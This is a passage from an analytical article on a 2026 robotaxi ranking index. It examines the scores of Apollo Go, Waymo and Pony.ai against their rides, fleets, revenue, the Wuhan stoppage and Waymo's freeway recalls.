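Between the two articles, the scores of Pony.ai, WeRide and Tesla changed by 1.6, 2.6 and 0.1 points, which gives a rough idea of how large *s* could be. If these changes were all random error, *s* would be about 1.2, which is at the limit. Some of the movement presumably reflected real changes in the companies' businesses, which would make *s* smaller. But three companies are too few for a reliable estimate, and the calculation leaves out mistakes that persist from one update to the next, such as a wrong fleet size. Apollo Go's lead on July 4 may well have been real by the index's own standard, but it was small enough for one or two errors to have produced it.

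If 36Kr had the names right, the lead was also fragile because each of the top two had just moved by 3.2 points in ten days, almost as much as the lead. Another movement of that kind could have reversed the order again before the end of July.

The larger gaps are much harder to close. On July 4, Waymo was 14.6 points ahead of Pony.ai, and WeRide was 14.2 points ahead of Tesla. Closing either gap would take a change of more than 56 points on a single factor weighted at 25 percent. The index therefore supports the claim that Apollo Go and Waymo are well ahead of everyone else much better than it supports any claim about which of them is first.

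### Headlines and a correction

Most of the coverage was about which company was first. Axios called Waymo "the clear robotaxi leader" and used both "Waymo lead" and "China's rise" in its headline. The next day, Scott (2026), in *Waymo Holds Robotaxi Lead As Chinese Rivals Close The Gap Globally*, wrote that Waymo continued to dominate the market. Chinese companies may have been closing the gap, but the index couldn't show this because it was one day old and had no published history.

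TechCrunch then put "China's dominance" in the headline of a newsletter that described Apollo Go as barely ahead. Other outlets left out how narrow the lead was. Boa Informação's *China lidera ranking de robotáxis em nova avaliação global* (2026) told Brazilian readers that China led the ranking. By June 23, TechWorldBD's *China's Rise in the Robotaxi Sector Amid Technological Competition* (2026) described the country as "overtaking the United States" and said the balance of power in technology was possibly shifting. All of this coverage followed from a change at the top of the ranking that had taken place within two days.

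The index scores companies, not countries. Three of the top five were Chinese in every reading, so it is reasonable to write about China's strength. But "dominance" is too strong a word, because six of the 16 companies were Chinese and at least seven were American, and an American company held second place by a narrow margin on the day of TechCrunch's headline. Axios found that Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide were all well ahead of Tesla and Zoox, a finding that drew less attention but has held up better.

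Chinese coverage did not always favour Chinese companies. The article on Sina described Chinese robotaxis as still a little behind, though it called Waymo's 3.1-point lead slight. But it presented Neolix's one-point lead over Starship in the delivery ranking as a runaway victory.

Autnmy AI listed both of the main American articles in its June 21 newsletter. The Road to Autonomy reproduced the Axios headline about Waymo's lead and noted that TechCrunch had reported that Apollo Go was ahead, but did not explain why the order had changed.

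Axios corrected its figures for Waymo, raising weekly paid trips from 250,000 to more than 500,000, but the ranking stayed the same. Apollo Go provided 350,000 rides in its busiest week in March, according to Sina, so the correction moves Waymo from well behind Apollo Go to well ahead of it in weekly rides.

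## Baidu's Apollo Go: first place with 81.3 points

Apollo Go provided a record 350,000 rides in one week in March 2026. On the evening of March 31, dozens of its cars stopped in traffic in the central Chinese city of Wuhan, where it ran its largest driverless service, and the company stopped taking orders there the next day. Passengers in Wuhan still could not order a ride on July 4, when Apollo Go ranked first in the index with 81.3 points. Either its business elsewhere made up for the loss, or OMEGA was still using figures from before the stoppage.

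### From Apollo to driverless rides in Wuhan

Baidu began Apollo in 2017 as a self-driving platform for other companies to build on. It launched Apollo Go, its own ride-hailing service, in August 2021, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026). A year later it started a commercial driverless service in Wuhan, and in June 2023 it received permission to charge for driverless rides in Pingshan, a district of Shenzhen, according to Huxiu's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026). By late 2025, all its services in mainland China were driverless, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Internet Giant Baidu Turns Profits Into USD1.6 Billion Loss*.

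Wuhan became the main test of whether the business could make money. FintecDaily reports an operating area there of 3,000 square kilometres, almost twice the size of Greater London, and a peak daily average of 20 rides per car. In August 2025 Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, told investors that Apollo Go had broken even on individual cars in the city. According to Huxiu, this means that a car's revenue covered its direct operating costs. It does not mean that Apollo Go as a whole made a profit, and companies calculate these costs differently.

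The result may also be hard to repeat elsewhere. Passengers wait too long when a city has too few cars, and each car gets fewer orders when there are too many. Local rules on fares, roads and new vehicles also affect the result.

### The RT6, its remote drivers and its fares

Apollo Go's newest car in Wuhan is the RT6, its sixth-generation robotaxi. Baidu said in 2024 that the car cost 204,600 yuan, just under $30,000 at the exchange rate in the company's accounts for March 2026. According to Huxiu, this was 60 percent less than the previous model, which implies that the older car cost about 511,500 yuan.

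The difference matters because robotaxi fares in China are low. If an RT6 lasts five years and provides 20 rides a day, its purchase price works out to about 5.60 yuan per ride, compared with 14 yuan for the older car. Apollo Go does not publish its revenue per ride, but Pony.ai reported 23 rides and 338 yuan of net revenue per car per day in Shenzhen, or about 14.70 yuan per ride. If Apollo Go earned the same, the older car's purchase price would take up almost all of its revenue per ride, leaving little for electricity, cleaning, repairs or staff.

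Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, describes both models in *Comparing Robotaxis*, an account of rides he took in early 2025. The RT6 seats one passenger in front and two in the back, and has a sliding rear door and a cover over the steering wheel. Its lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, appeared to have no moving parts, while the main lidar on the older car rotates. The software combines lidar and camera data with detailed road maps made in advance.

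Baidu also trains the software in simulation. On November 3, 2026, it launched Apollo World, an AI system that generates artificial camera and lidar data for up to 100,000 kilometres of driving a day. Baidu compared this daily distance to three years of road testing by one car with a safety operator, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinas Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026). Apollo Go's real cars drove about 370,000 kilometres a day in the third quarter of 2026, nearly four times as far. The simulator is therefore probably more useful for creating rare and dangerous situations than for adding distance.

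According to Smith, when the software needs help, a remote driver at a support centre in Wuhan steers, brakes and accelerates with controls like those in a car. Smith could not tell when this happened on his own trips, but he suspected it several times because the car drove more assertively. Some rides that Baidu reports as "fully driverless" may therefore include stretches in which a person drove remotely.

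Smith also asked what would happen if a remote driver failed to respond. Baidu's Level 4 label would be correct if the car could stop safely on its own, but Level 3 would arguably be more accurate if the car ended up in an unreasonably dangerous position while waiting.

### Smith's rides in Wuhan and San Francisco

Smith rode several times with Apollo Go in Wuhan and with Waymo in San Francisco. He stressed that some comparisons are difficult because the two cities differ greatly in size, density and driving habits. He also warned that a few rides can show that a system is unsafe but not that it is safe. He left out anything he had learned in private conversations with developers.

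Smith thought Apollo Go drove like a cautious human and Waymo like a cautious robot. Apollo Go's cars hesitated where many people would have gone, and never exceeded 72 kilometres an hour on freeways with a limit of 80. Waymo's cars signalled lane changes and then abandoned them. Apollo Go's trips tended to involve harder situations, such as complex merges and traffic officers giving directions. They also included mistakes that a passenger would notice. One car braked abruptly near an exit, and another got stuck between two streams of merging traffic. Smith suspected that a remote driver got it out.

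Apollo Go used freeways and served Wuhan's airport but not its central business district. Waymo covered the centre of San Francisco but not the airport, and it did not appear to use freeways, which at least doubled the length of one trip. Waymo picked passengers up at or near their address, while Apollo Go stopped only at fixed points, some nearly two kilometres from places inside its operating area. If another vehicle blocked the exact spot, the Apollo Go car waited.

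Apollo Go rides were generally cheaper than equivalent Didi rides, while Waymo rides cost at least as much as Uber rides. Low prices attract orders but reduce revenue per ride. Apollo Go required a Chinese identity card, so most foreigners could not order a car.

Smith made these observations more than a year before the index existed. By June 2026 Waymo was running on freeways, so at least one of Apollo Go's advantages had shrunk.

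### The stoppage in Wuhan

On the evening of March 31, 2026, Wuhan's traffic police began receiving reports of Apollo Go cars stuck in the road. ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) put the number at about 80 to 100, some on the city's ring roads, and reported several rear-end crashes. The AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI, cites reports of at least 100 cars. Police said passengers got out safely and nobody was hurt.

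One passenger reached customer service through the emergency button within seconds, opened the door and walked away with the promise of a refund. Another said that the system cut off his emergency calls several times and that he rang the hotline more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to ifeng's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). ifeng also described a passenger who spent almost two hours on an elevated road before police came to help. An unlocked door is little help there because passengers who get out have to walk into traffic.

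The police initially blamed a system failure. According to ifeng, the cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered a safety routine that made them stop where they were. If this is right, the incident helps answer Smith's question about Level 4, because the cars stopped without human help and SAE International's standard allows a stop in a traffic lane. But such a stop can cause a crash on a fast road at night, and the same fault affected dozens of cars at once. A low crash rate per kilometre in normal driving is weak evidence that the cars are safe during a failure of this kind.

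A draft national safety standard, completed on June 16, requires the car's own system to choose a reasonable way to continue or stop when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. China had suspended robotaxi authorisations for several months but was granting them again by July 23, according to San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026). Regulators also told companies to inspect their own operations, which slowed the expansion of several of Apollo Go's competitors.

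The pause in Wuhan lasted longer than the official tone in April had suggested. On June 26, Wang (2026) wrote in *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑* that residents had not seen an Apollo Go car on the road for nearly two months. In early August, users reported that they could order rides again in three outer districts. FintecDaily found that passengers completed trips in the city's economic development zone, while in Caidian district the app accepted orders but often no car was available.

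It is unclear how far the service has recovered since then. Huxiu reported that in November, local officials told residents Apollo Go was conducting road tests in the development zone to prepare for a gradual return to commercial service. The August rides may have been part of a small trial, or the company may have cut the service back again. Neither explanation suggests that service in Wuhan had returned to its earlier scale by the end of November.

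Baidu has said little in public about the failure. Its customer service confirmed the suspension on April 1, and the city's transport bureau promised to publish the results of its investigation. FintecDaily reported that by September 5 Apollo Go had not explained the cause, said what it had changed, or answered a journalist's questions from August 26. In its first-quarter results, published on May 18, Baidu (2026) did not mention the stoppage and praised Apollo Go's "outstanding safety record", a phrase it used again in August.

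In November Li went further and said Apollo Go's safety record was about ten times that of human drivers, according to Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026). Checking this would require the number and severity of crashes, the distance driven and comparable figures for human drivers on similar roads. Baidu's first-quarter results include only the distance. Even if the claim is true of injuries per kilometre, that measure could leave out events like those on the evening of March 31.

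### Rides, vehicles and revenue

Baidu's own figures, which are unaudited, show fast growth in 2025 and a levelling off around the turn of the year.

| Quarter | Driverless rides | Weekly rides | Rides since launch | Cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | over 2.2 million | no figure | no figure | 16 |
| Q3 2025 | 3.1 million | over 250,000 on average in October | over 17 million | 22 |
| Q4 2025 | 3.4 million | peak over 300,000 | over 20 million by February | 26 |
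| Q1 2026 | 3.2 million | peak over 350,000 in March | over 22 million by April | 27 |

The first-quarter total averages about 249,000 rides a week, so the March peak was about 40 percent above that average. The stoppage came too late in the quarter to explain the difference. Baidu confirms the weekly peak that 36Kr reported, but a peak week is a poor comparison for another company's typical week. Baidu also does not state how many rides passengers paid for.

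Losing Wuhan reduced Apollo Go's ridership in the following months. Its total rides passed 23 million by August, according to Quartr's *Baidu (BIDU) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026). If Baidu rounds down to the nearest million, Apollo Go provided fewer than 2 million rides in the three or more months after its April count. At the first quarter's pace, it would have provided at least 3.2 million. Ridership had therefore probably fallen by more than a third by the time the index ranked Apollo Go first.

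Apollo Go has since shown signs of recovery. Its cars drove about 34 million kilometres in the third quarter, and driverless orders in Shenzhen rose about 170 percent from the previous quarter, according to Yang (2026), in *百度Q3财报*. By October the service's "footprint" had reached 30 cities. But Yang's summary contains no ride total, and the distance includes testing. Huxiu points out that Baidu disclosed neither the size of the Shenzhen fleet nor the orders per car, so the growth could have come from busier cars or from more of them.

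The other two figures in the 36Kr article, 3,500 vehicles and 11 Chinese cities, match Axios' numbers for Waymo and are much less certain than the weekly peak. Baidu gave no fleet size in its first-quarter results, and Huxiu, citing the business magazine Caixin, reports that Apollo Go has not published one. A fleet of 3,500 is possible, since it would mean about 14 rides per car per day in the record week. A fleet of 2,500 would mean about 20, the peak reported for Wuhan, so the calculation cannot confirm either fleet size. FintecDaily counts about 20 Chinese cities for Apollo Go. The figure of 11 may include only cities with a full commercial service, but a mix-up with Waymo is at least as likely.

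Baidu does not disclose robotaxi revenue either. In its first-quarter results, it divided the 13.6 billion yuan from its AI businesses into cloud computing (8.8 billion), applications (2.5 billion) and marketing (2.3 billion). Because these three add up to the total, Apollo Go's revenue must be too small to show after rounding or be included in another category, such as the 2.2 billion yuan listed as "Others".

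By a rough estimate, robotaxi rides bring in only a small share of Baidu's revenue. At Pony.ai's 14.70 yuan per ride in Shenzhen, 3.2 million rides would bring in about 47 million yuan, or $6.8 million, in a quarter when Baidu's total revenue was 32.1 billion yuan. Apollo Go's fares may be quite different, but even at 100 yuan per ride, far more than a cheap city taxi service could charge, robotaxis would contribute only about 1 percent of that revenue.

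### Which foreign services carry passengers

A sponsored article on Caixin's website (2026) said Apollo Go entered the overseas markets of Hong Kong, London, Dubai, Switzerland and Kazakhstan in the second quarter of 2026. Of these markets, only Dubai had a driverless commercial Apollo Go service. Tests in London did not begin until late July, after the quarter had ended.

| Place | What Apollo Go was doing by November 2026 | Driverless rides for paying passengers |
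|---|---|---|
| Dubai | Commercial service, with an expanded area and fleet | Yes |
| Abu Dhabi | Driverless fleet with the local company AutoGo | Unclear |
| Hong Kong | Driverless tests on the airport island | No, tests only |
| London | Road tests with Uber and Lyft's Freenow | No, planned for 2027 |
| Switzerland | Road tests with the bus operator PostBus | No, tests only |
| Kazakhstan | Agreement to explore a service | No |

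Apollo Go began road tests in Dubai in August 2025. Passengers could use its app there from March 2026, and by May its cars were driving without safety operators in several zones. In the third quarter it enlarged the operating area and doubled the fleet, according to Yang. This is the largest driverless fleet in the city, according to Caixin's sponsored article. Without a number of cars, the size of the increase is unclear.

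Tests in Abu Dhabi also started in August 2025, and in November Apollo Go and AutoGo announced an expansion of their driverless fleet. This is good evidence that the cars could run without safety operators, but weaker evidence of commercial success. Baidu mentioned only Dubai when describing its Middle Eastern operations in its first-quarter 2026 results.

Apollo Go charges no fares in Hong Kong, but testing there is technically demanding because traffic drives on the left. In the second quarter, it received the territory's first permit for driverless tests. Baidu says Apollo Go is the first company in the world to run such tests in a left-hand-traffic market. The experience should help in London, where TechNode reported the start of road tests on July 29 and where Waymo is also competing.

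A city count can include places where no service is running. Yicai Global's count of 22 cities for the third quarter of 2025 included new "deployments" in Switzerland, where Apollo Go and PostBus plan a service called AmiGo. But in May 2026 Baidu wrote that road tests there were still to come, and they began only in June. In Kazakhstan, Baidu has signed a memorandum with Turlov Private Holding to explore ride-hailing together, but it doesn't commit either company to putting cars on the road.

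Baidu now seems less interested in adding cities. According to Huxiu, Li told investors on the third-quarter call that Apollo Go would concentrate on places with the strongest demand and try to keep its cars busier. This should make the business healthier, even if it expands more slowly.

### Apollo Go on the six factors

If the index is a weighted sum in which the other three factors can add at most 30 points, a total of 81.3 means that OMEGA gave Apollo Go a weighted average of at least 73 on operations, scale and revenue, three months after the suspension in Wuhan.

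Apollo Go's record supports a high score for operations. It had run driverless services in several large Chinese cities for years and had opened one in Dubai. The main arguments against a high score are the closure of its largest market and the unknown amount of remote driving. On scale, the evidence depends heavily on the date. A quarter with 3.2 million driverless rides justifies a place near the top, but the latest quarterly results available on July 4 covered only the period up to March 31, and the August results that showed the slowdown came six weeks later. OMEGA could have read about Wuhan in the press, but if it relied mainly on company filings, it would have scored a business considerably larger than the one then operating.

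Revenue has the least support of the three. If revenue counts for 20 percent of the composite, a zero would have capped Apollo Go at 80, below its actual 81.3. In that case, OMEGA must have given Apollo Go some credit for revenue even though Baidu does not publish the figure, perhaps by using rides as a substitute. That would count the same rides under both scale and revenue, and would favour a company with many cheap trips over one with fewer expensive ones.

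Partnerships are easier to verify because the partners can confirm them. Freenow itself announced the London tests, and Apollo Go also works with Uber, PostBus and AutoGo. The RT6's low cost is a manufacturing strength if Baidu's figure is accurate. But the cost per car does not show how many cars Baidu has built or can build, which is hard to judge because the fleet size is missing.

Police reported no injuries in Wuhan, and Apollo Go had driven more than 220 million driverless kilometres by May, so a generous reading of its safety record could produce a respectable score. If the factor instead measures transparency, as Axios' wording suggests, a high score would be difficult to defend, because in September the company had still not explained why its cars stopped in March.

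## Waymo: second place with 78 points

Waymo provides about ten times as many rides as it did in early 2024, most of them in three American metropolitan areas. It began as a Google project in 2009 and opened its service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, then in San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2024, according to Asplund's *Waymo vs. Tesla vs. Baidu*, an analysis for the research firm Sacra. In 2026 Waymo had to take its cars off freeways twice because they kept driving into closed lanes.

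### From 50,000 to 500,000 rides a week

Waymo's paid rides grew from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 by April 2026. Axios reported "more than 500,000" in June, and an October article on Huxiu gives the same figure, so these reports don't show how much, if at all, ridership has grown since April.

Recall filings give more exact fleet counts than press reports because Waymo owns every car and must tell the regulator how many a defect affects. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covered 1,212 vehicles with software from before November 7, 2024, and its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covered 3,871. Waymo filed the second report on June 17, the same day Axios put the whole fleet at 3,500. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported two further recalls in November, each covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently the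 entire fleet.

| Date | Paid rides a week | Vehicles | US cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 50,000 | no figure | up to 5 |
| November 2024 | no figure | about 1,200 | no figure |
| June 2026 | over 500,000 | 3,500 (Axios), at least 3,871 (NHTSA) | 11 |
| October 2026 | over 500,000 | over 4,000 | 15 |
| November 2026 | no new figure | 4,488 | 15 |

The June recall excluded cars that could not drive on freeways without a person on board. If Waymo had any such cars, its fleet grew by fewer than 617 vehicles between June and November. The number of cities is also uncertain. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, counted 15 in November, while Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, cited the company's figure of 13 "operating areas". One area may cover more than one city.

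Most of these cities account for few rides. Asplund estimates about 250,000 weekly rides in San Francisco, 100,000 in Phoenix and 90,000 in Los Angeles, together 88 percent of a weekly total of 500,000. That would leave about 60,000 for the other eight cities on the June list.

State data support the California part of this estimate. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that rides there reached 330,400 a week in April, close to Asplund's combined 340,000 for San Francisco and Los Angeles. They fell to about 315,000 in June and 288,000 in July and August, then rose to a record 357,000 in September. That was 50 percent more than a year earlier but only 8 percent above the April peak.

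Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter, 18 percent more than in the second, but provided 3 percent fewer rides. Cars had no rider on board for 47.9 percent of those miles, up from 41.1 percent. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have outgrown demand, or that Waymo was using cars to prepare for new areas, since in August the state approved an expansion to 18 counties. A score based on fleet size or total mileage would have risen even though Waymo provided fewer rides.

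### Cars, costs and remote staff

Waymo's cars combine cameras, radar and lidar with detailed maps, as the Korean news site iNews24 explained in September 2026. Radar measures the speed of other objects, and cameras can read signs and traffic lights. The maps are less useful when a road crew has closed a lane overnight.

Waymo's fifth-generation system runs on converted Jaguar cars that cost about $150,000 each, by Asplund's estimate. The sixth generation includes the Ojai, a van made by the Chinese manufacturer Zeekr. *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities* (Washenko, 2026) reports that Waymo opened the van to all riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles in August. Hyundai is to supply Waymo with Ioniq 5 cars from a plant in Savannah, Georgia, and Waymo is working with Toyota on a fleet planned for 2027. Asplund expects the Zeekr and Hyundai vehicles to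 cost less than $50,000 each.

Baidu's cheaper car does not by itself give it a better margin than Waymo. If a car lasts five years and provides 20 rides a day, its purchase price works out to $4.11 per ride for a Jaguar and $1.37 for a $50,000 vehicle. Asplund puts Waymo's average fare at about $20, so those amounts are 21 percent and 7 percent of the fare. Apollo Go's RT6 costs only about 80 cents per ride, but that is 38 percent of the fare if Apollo Go earns as little per ride as Pony.ai does in Shenzhen.

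California's data show roughly how often Waymo's remote staff step in, which the company had refused to disclose. Hubbard counts 161,824 stops in the third quarter at which remote staff helped a car, about four for every 100 rides or one every 206 miles. That averages 73 an hour in California alone, so with about 70 remote staff on duty, each would have handled roughly one Californian stop an hour, plus requests from other states. Staff could manage this on an ordinary day, but not if several hundred cars asked for help within a few minutes.

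Passengers order most rides through Waymo's own app. According to Asplund, a ride costs about $3 more than with Uber or Lyft, and passengers wait 15 to 20 minutes instead of about six. Asplund thinks people pay for privacy and predictability. In June Waymo (2026) introduced an invitation-only membership for frequent riders, who pay a monthly fee for faster pickups and a 10 percent credit. In Austin and Atlanta, Uber supplies the passengers until a planned split in 2028, and Waymo cars provided about a fifth of Uber's rides in Austin. Waymo pays other companies to look after its vehicles. For example, Moove handles charging and maintenance, and Element manages the fleet in San Diego.

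### The June recall

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, according to *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk* (Knutsson, 2026). By the following autumn, the rides were available in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

The first failures in the recall report happened in Phoenix. One car on April 11, 2026 and five on April 19 drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones that road authorities had planned in advance. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it tracked closures.

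On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and entered active construction lanes. Waymo told NHTSA that the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a couple riding in a car that sped through a construction zone with police behind it. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on June 8 its safety board decided to issue a recall.

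The affected Waymo cars kept working on city streets and had only their software replaced, although headlines such as ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026) suggest that they left the road. When Waymo first filed the NHTSA report on June 17, it described the remedy in general terms and promised an update. According to the July 2 version, the new software recognises freeway construction zones better, gives them priority over other hazards and slows the car when it may be inside one. It also responds better to emergency vehicles there. Waymo also changed its procedures for planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a zone.

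All the driverless cars had the new software by June 29. Waymo told NHTSA that it began resuming freeway driving on June 25, but Hubbard dates the return to the end of July. Both dates can be right if the cars returned to freeways before most passengers could ride in them there. In that case, few or no customers could ride on freeways on July 4, when the index ranked Waymo second.

The restriction probably reduced the number of rides, since California's weekly figure fell while it was in force and recovered after freeway access returned. Other causes may have contributed, because something besides freeway access was also changing: the average trip was longer in the third quarter than in the second, even though freeways were open to passengers for only part of the third quarter. Waymo continued to expand during the restriction, from 11 cities in June to 15 by mid-September. Brulte had expected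 the missing freeway fix to hold back expansion, but most of Waymo's areas had no freeway service before the restriction.

### The second halt in November

The remedy did not last, and Waymo recorded eight more incidents involving closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6. On November 5, three of its cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, another tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo changed its software that day to keep cars away from closed lanes, but three more cars entered a coned-off area on November 9.

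California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting November 11. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a spokesman said that the cars posed an "imminent hazard" to public safety and that the incidents had continued despite the measures taken after May 18. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every state, though it still tests on freeways with people behind the wheel. By the end of November, Waymo had no final fix, and the DMV had given no date for lifting the ban.

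Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the November recall over closed lanes, but the number of incidents had hardly changed since the spring. The June filing describes 13 cars entering construction zones over 38 days in April and May, and Waymo recorded 11 incidents over 40 days in October and November. The fleet was larger in the autumn, and Waymo has not published freeway mileage for either period, so the rate per mile may have fallen. Even so, the problem was still serious enough for a regulator to intervene after an update that Waymo had presented as the remedy.

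Waymo had a similar problem with school buses. In December 2025 it recalled software that let its cars drive on after stopping for a school bus whose red lights were still flashing, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the fix had worked, because most of the violations came after Waymo said the fix was in place, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

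### Stalled cars in San Francisco

Waymo has also had failures that affected many cars at once. In December 2025, a large power cut in San Francisco knocked out the traffic lights, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions. Huxiu reports that even emergency vehicles could not get through, and that the mayor asked regulators to halt Waymo's expansion until it met stricter safety conditions. During the July 4 fireworks in 2026, dozens of Waymo cars caused a large traffic jam near the Golden Gate Bridge.

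Huxiu blames the lack of a fallback for when city infrastructure fails and of emergency plans agreed between Waymo and the city. It quotes no response from Waymo to either incident. Remote staffing may be part of the problem, because if all the cars needed help at once, most would have to wait, and they may be blocking the road.

Apollo Go lost its largest market for months because of the Wuhan stoppage, whereas Waymo went on to carry a record number of passengers in California in September.

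### Revenue and the $5 billion loan

Alphabet does not report Waymo's revenue separately, so outsiders estimate it. Sacra's estimates are annualised, showing what Waymo would earn in a year at its current pace. They rise from $125 million at the end of 2024 to $284 million a year later and $355 million in February 2026. At $20 a ride, the last figure equals about 341,000 rides a week. The 500,000 weekly rides reported in April would bring in about $520 million a year at the same fare.

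By these estimates, Waymo earned about $6.8 million a week in February. If Apollo Go earned as much per ride as Pony.ai, it would have taken the whole first quarter to earn about the same amount. Both figures are rough, but Apollo Go would have to earn about 13 times as much per ride as Pony.ai to match Waymo's revenue.

Asplund estimates that in San Francisco, Waymo has about 63 percent of its revenue left after the direct costs of providing rides, but before research and other central costs. Waymo has raised more than $27 billion in total, and Alphabet contributed $13 billion of its latest $16 billion round.

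On October 8, 2026, Waymo took out a $5 billion loan, its first debt financing. According to Huxiu, the lenders include the investment firms Blackstone, PIMCO and Sixth Street, and the collateral is Waymo's intellectual property. The lenders evidently consider the technology valuable even if Waymo cannot repay them from fares. The loan is about 14 times Waymo's annualised February revenue, so the company will need much faster growth, or more money from Alphabet, to repay it.

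### Tokyo in 2027

As of November 2026, Waymo had no driverless service for paying passengers outside the United States. It plans to start one in Tokyo in 2027 with Nihon Kotsu, Japan's largest taxi company, and the taxi app GO. According to iNews24, Nihon Kotsu's drivers have been collecting road data in Waymo cars since 2025. The service still needs government approval. It would then open to the public and grow to about 100 cars. Passengers could order them through Waymo's app or GO.

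A fleet of 100 cars in Tokyo would be about 2 percent of Waymo's current fleet, so the city will add little to its total rides at first. Tokyo matters more as a test of whether the system can work under foreign traffic rules and with a local partner that already has customers. Waymo is also testing in London and has more than 20 other cities on its list. In New York, state rules still require a person in the car.

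### How a company with more rides could come second

A composite of 78 is low for a company with Waymo's rides and revenue. If OMEGA had given Waymo 95 on each of operations, scale and revenue, those scores would have contributed 66.5 of the 78 points, and Waymo would have averaged only 38 on partnerships, manufacturing and safety. With 85 on each of the first three, it would have averaged 62 on the others.

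Waymo could have lost points on partnerships and manufacturing. Uber dropped Waymo's cars in Phoenix in June, while Apollo Go was working with Uber, Freenow and PostBus abroad. But Waymo needs Uber less because passengers use its own app, so rewarding partnerships may penalise a company for doing well alone. In July, Waymo depended on expensive converted Jaguars, and the Ojai was not yet open to all riders, while Apollo Go's RT6 was cheaper and already in wide use.

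Presence abroad could count under operations, scale or partnerships, although it is not a separate factor in the index. Apollo Go had a driverless commercial service in Dubai by July, and Waymo had no comparable service abroad.

If the safety factor measures transparency, Waymo should be well ahead, because its June recall filing gives dates, causes and the number of cars.

These weaknesses would have to be severe to explain the result on their own. If Waymo led Apollo Go by an average of 10 points on operations, scale and revenue, it would gain 7 points on the composite, and Apollo Go would need an average lead of 34 points on the other three factors to finish 3.3 points ahead. OMEGA more likely gave the two companies similar scores on the heavily weighted factors. Baidu's outdated ride figures may have helped Apollo Go keep up, since Waymo's rides in California had fallen only about 5 percent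 between the April peak and June.

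## Pony.ai, WeRide and Tesla: third to fifth place

Pony.ai, WeRide and Tesla have all grown quickly since the July 4 ranking, so their scores reflect much smaller businesses than they now run. Pony.ai added about 800 robotaxis in the third quarter, and WeRide's Middle Eastern fleet grew by half between July and October. The number of Teslas on the Texas register of autonomous vehicles rose from 69 in mid-June to 1,507 in mid-November.

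### Pony.ai: 63.4 points

Robotaxis were a small part of Pony.ai's business until recently. According to Huxiu, they brought in $7.3 million in 2024, less than 10 percent of the company's revenue, while its self-driving trucks brought in more than five times as much. Pony.ai had also tried to sell driver-assistance software to carmakers, but gave up in the third quarter of 2024, partly because the cars meant to use it never reached mass production.

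Pony.ai reported $44.6 million in revenue for the third quarter of 2026 in a stock-exchange filing, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). Robotaxis brought in $17.8 million, trucks $18 million, and technology for other companies $8.9 million.

| Quarter | Robotaxi revenue | Robotaxi fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $6.7 million | 961 (November 23, 2025) |
| Q1 2026 | about $8.5 million | over 1,400 (late April) |
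| Q2 2026 | $12.1 million | 1,975 (June 30) |
| Q3 2026 | $17.8 million | 2,768 (September 30) |

The second-quarter figures come from AutoTechInsight's *Pony.ai reports second-quarter robo-taxi revenue up 691.2% to $12.1 million* (2026), and the first-quarter revenue is the nine-month total in the filing minus the second and third quarters. As with Apollo Go, the latest quarterly results available to OMEGA on July 4 were for the first quarter. If OMEGA also relied on the April fleet figure, it scored the company on a fleet about half the size of the one it had in September.

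Pony.ai runs driverless commercial services in Guangzhou, Shenzhen, Beijing and Shanghai. In Guangzhou it has joined its operating areas in the city centre and the southern district of Nansha into one of more than 1,000 square kilometres. In Shenzhen it serves Bao'an airport, where it says no other company offers driverless commercial rides. It has begun deploying cars in Hangzhou, Chongqing and part of Zhuhai, though, as with Apollo Go's city count, this does not necessarily mean that passengers can order a ride there. It aims to reach 20 cities and 3,500 robotaxis worldwide by the end of 2026.

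The robotaxi revenue in the filing includes both passenger fares and income from selling robotaxis to partners, with Pony.ai supplying the software. The filing does not separate the two, but a rough calculation shows that car sales and related fees make up a large share. Pony.ai had about 2,370 robotaxis on average during the quarter. If every one of them had earned 338 yuan a day, the company's figure for Shenzhen, fares would have come to about 74 million yuan ($11 million), or 62 percent of robotaxi revenue. The true share is probably lower, because new cars take time to enter service and partners are likely to keep part of the fares from the cars they own.

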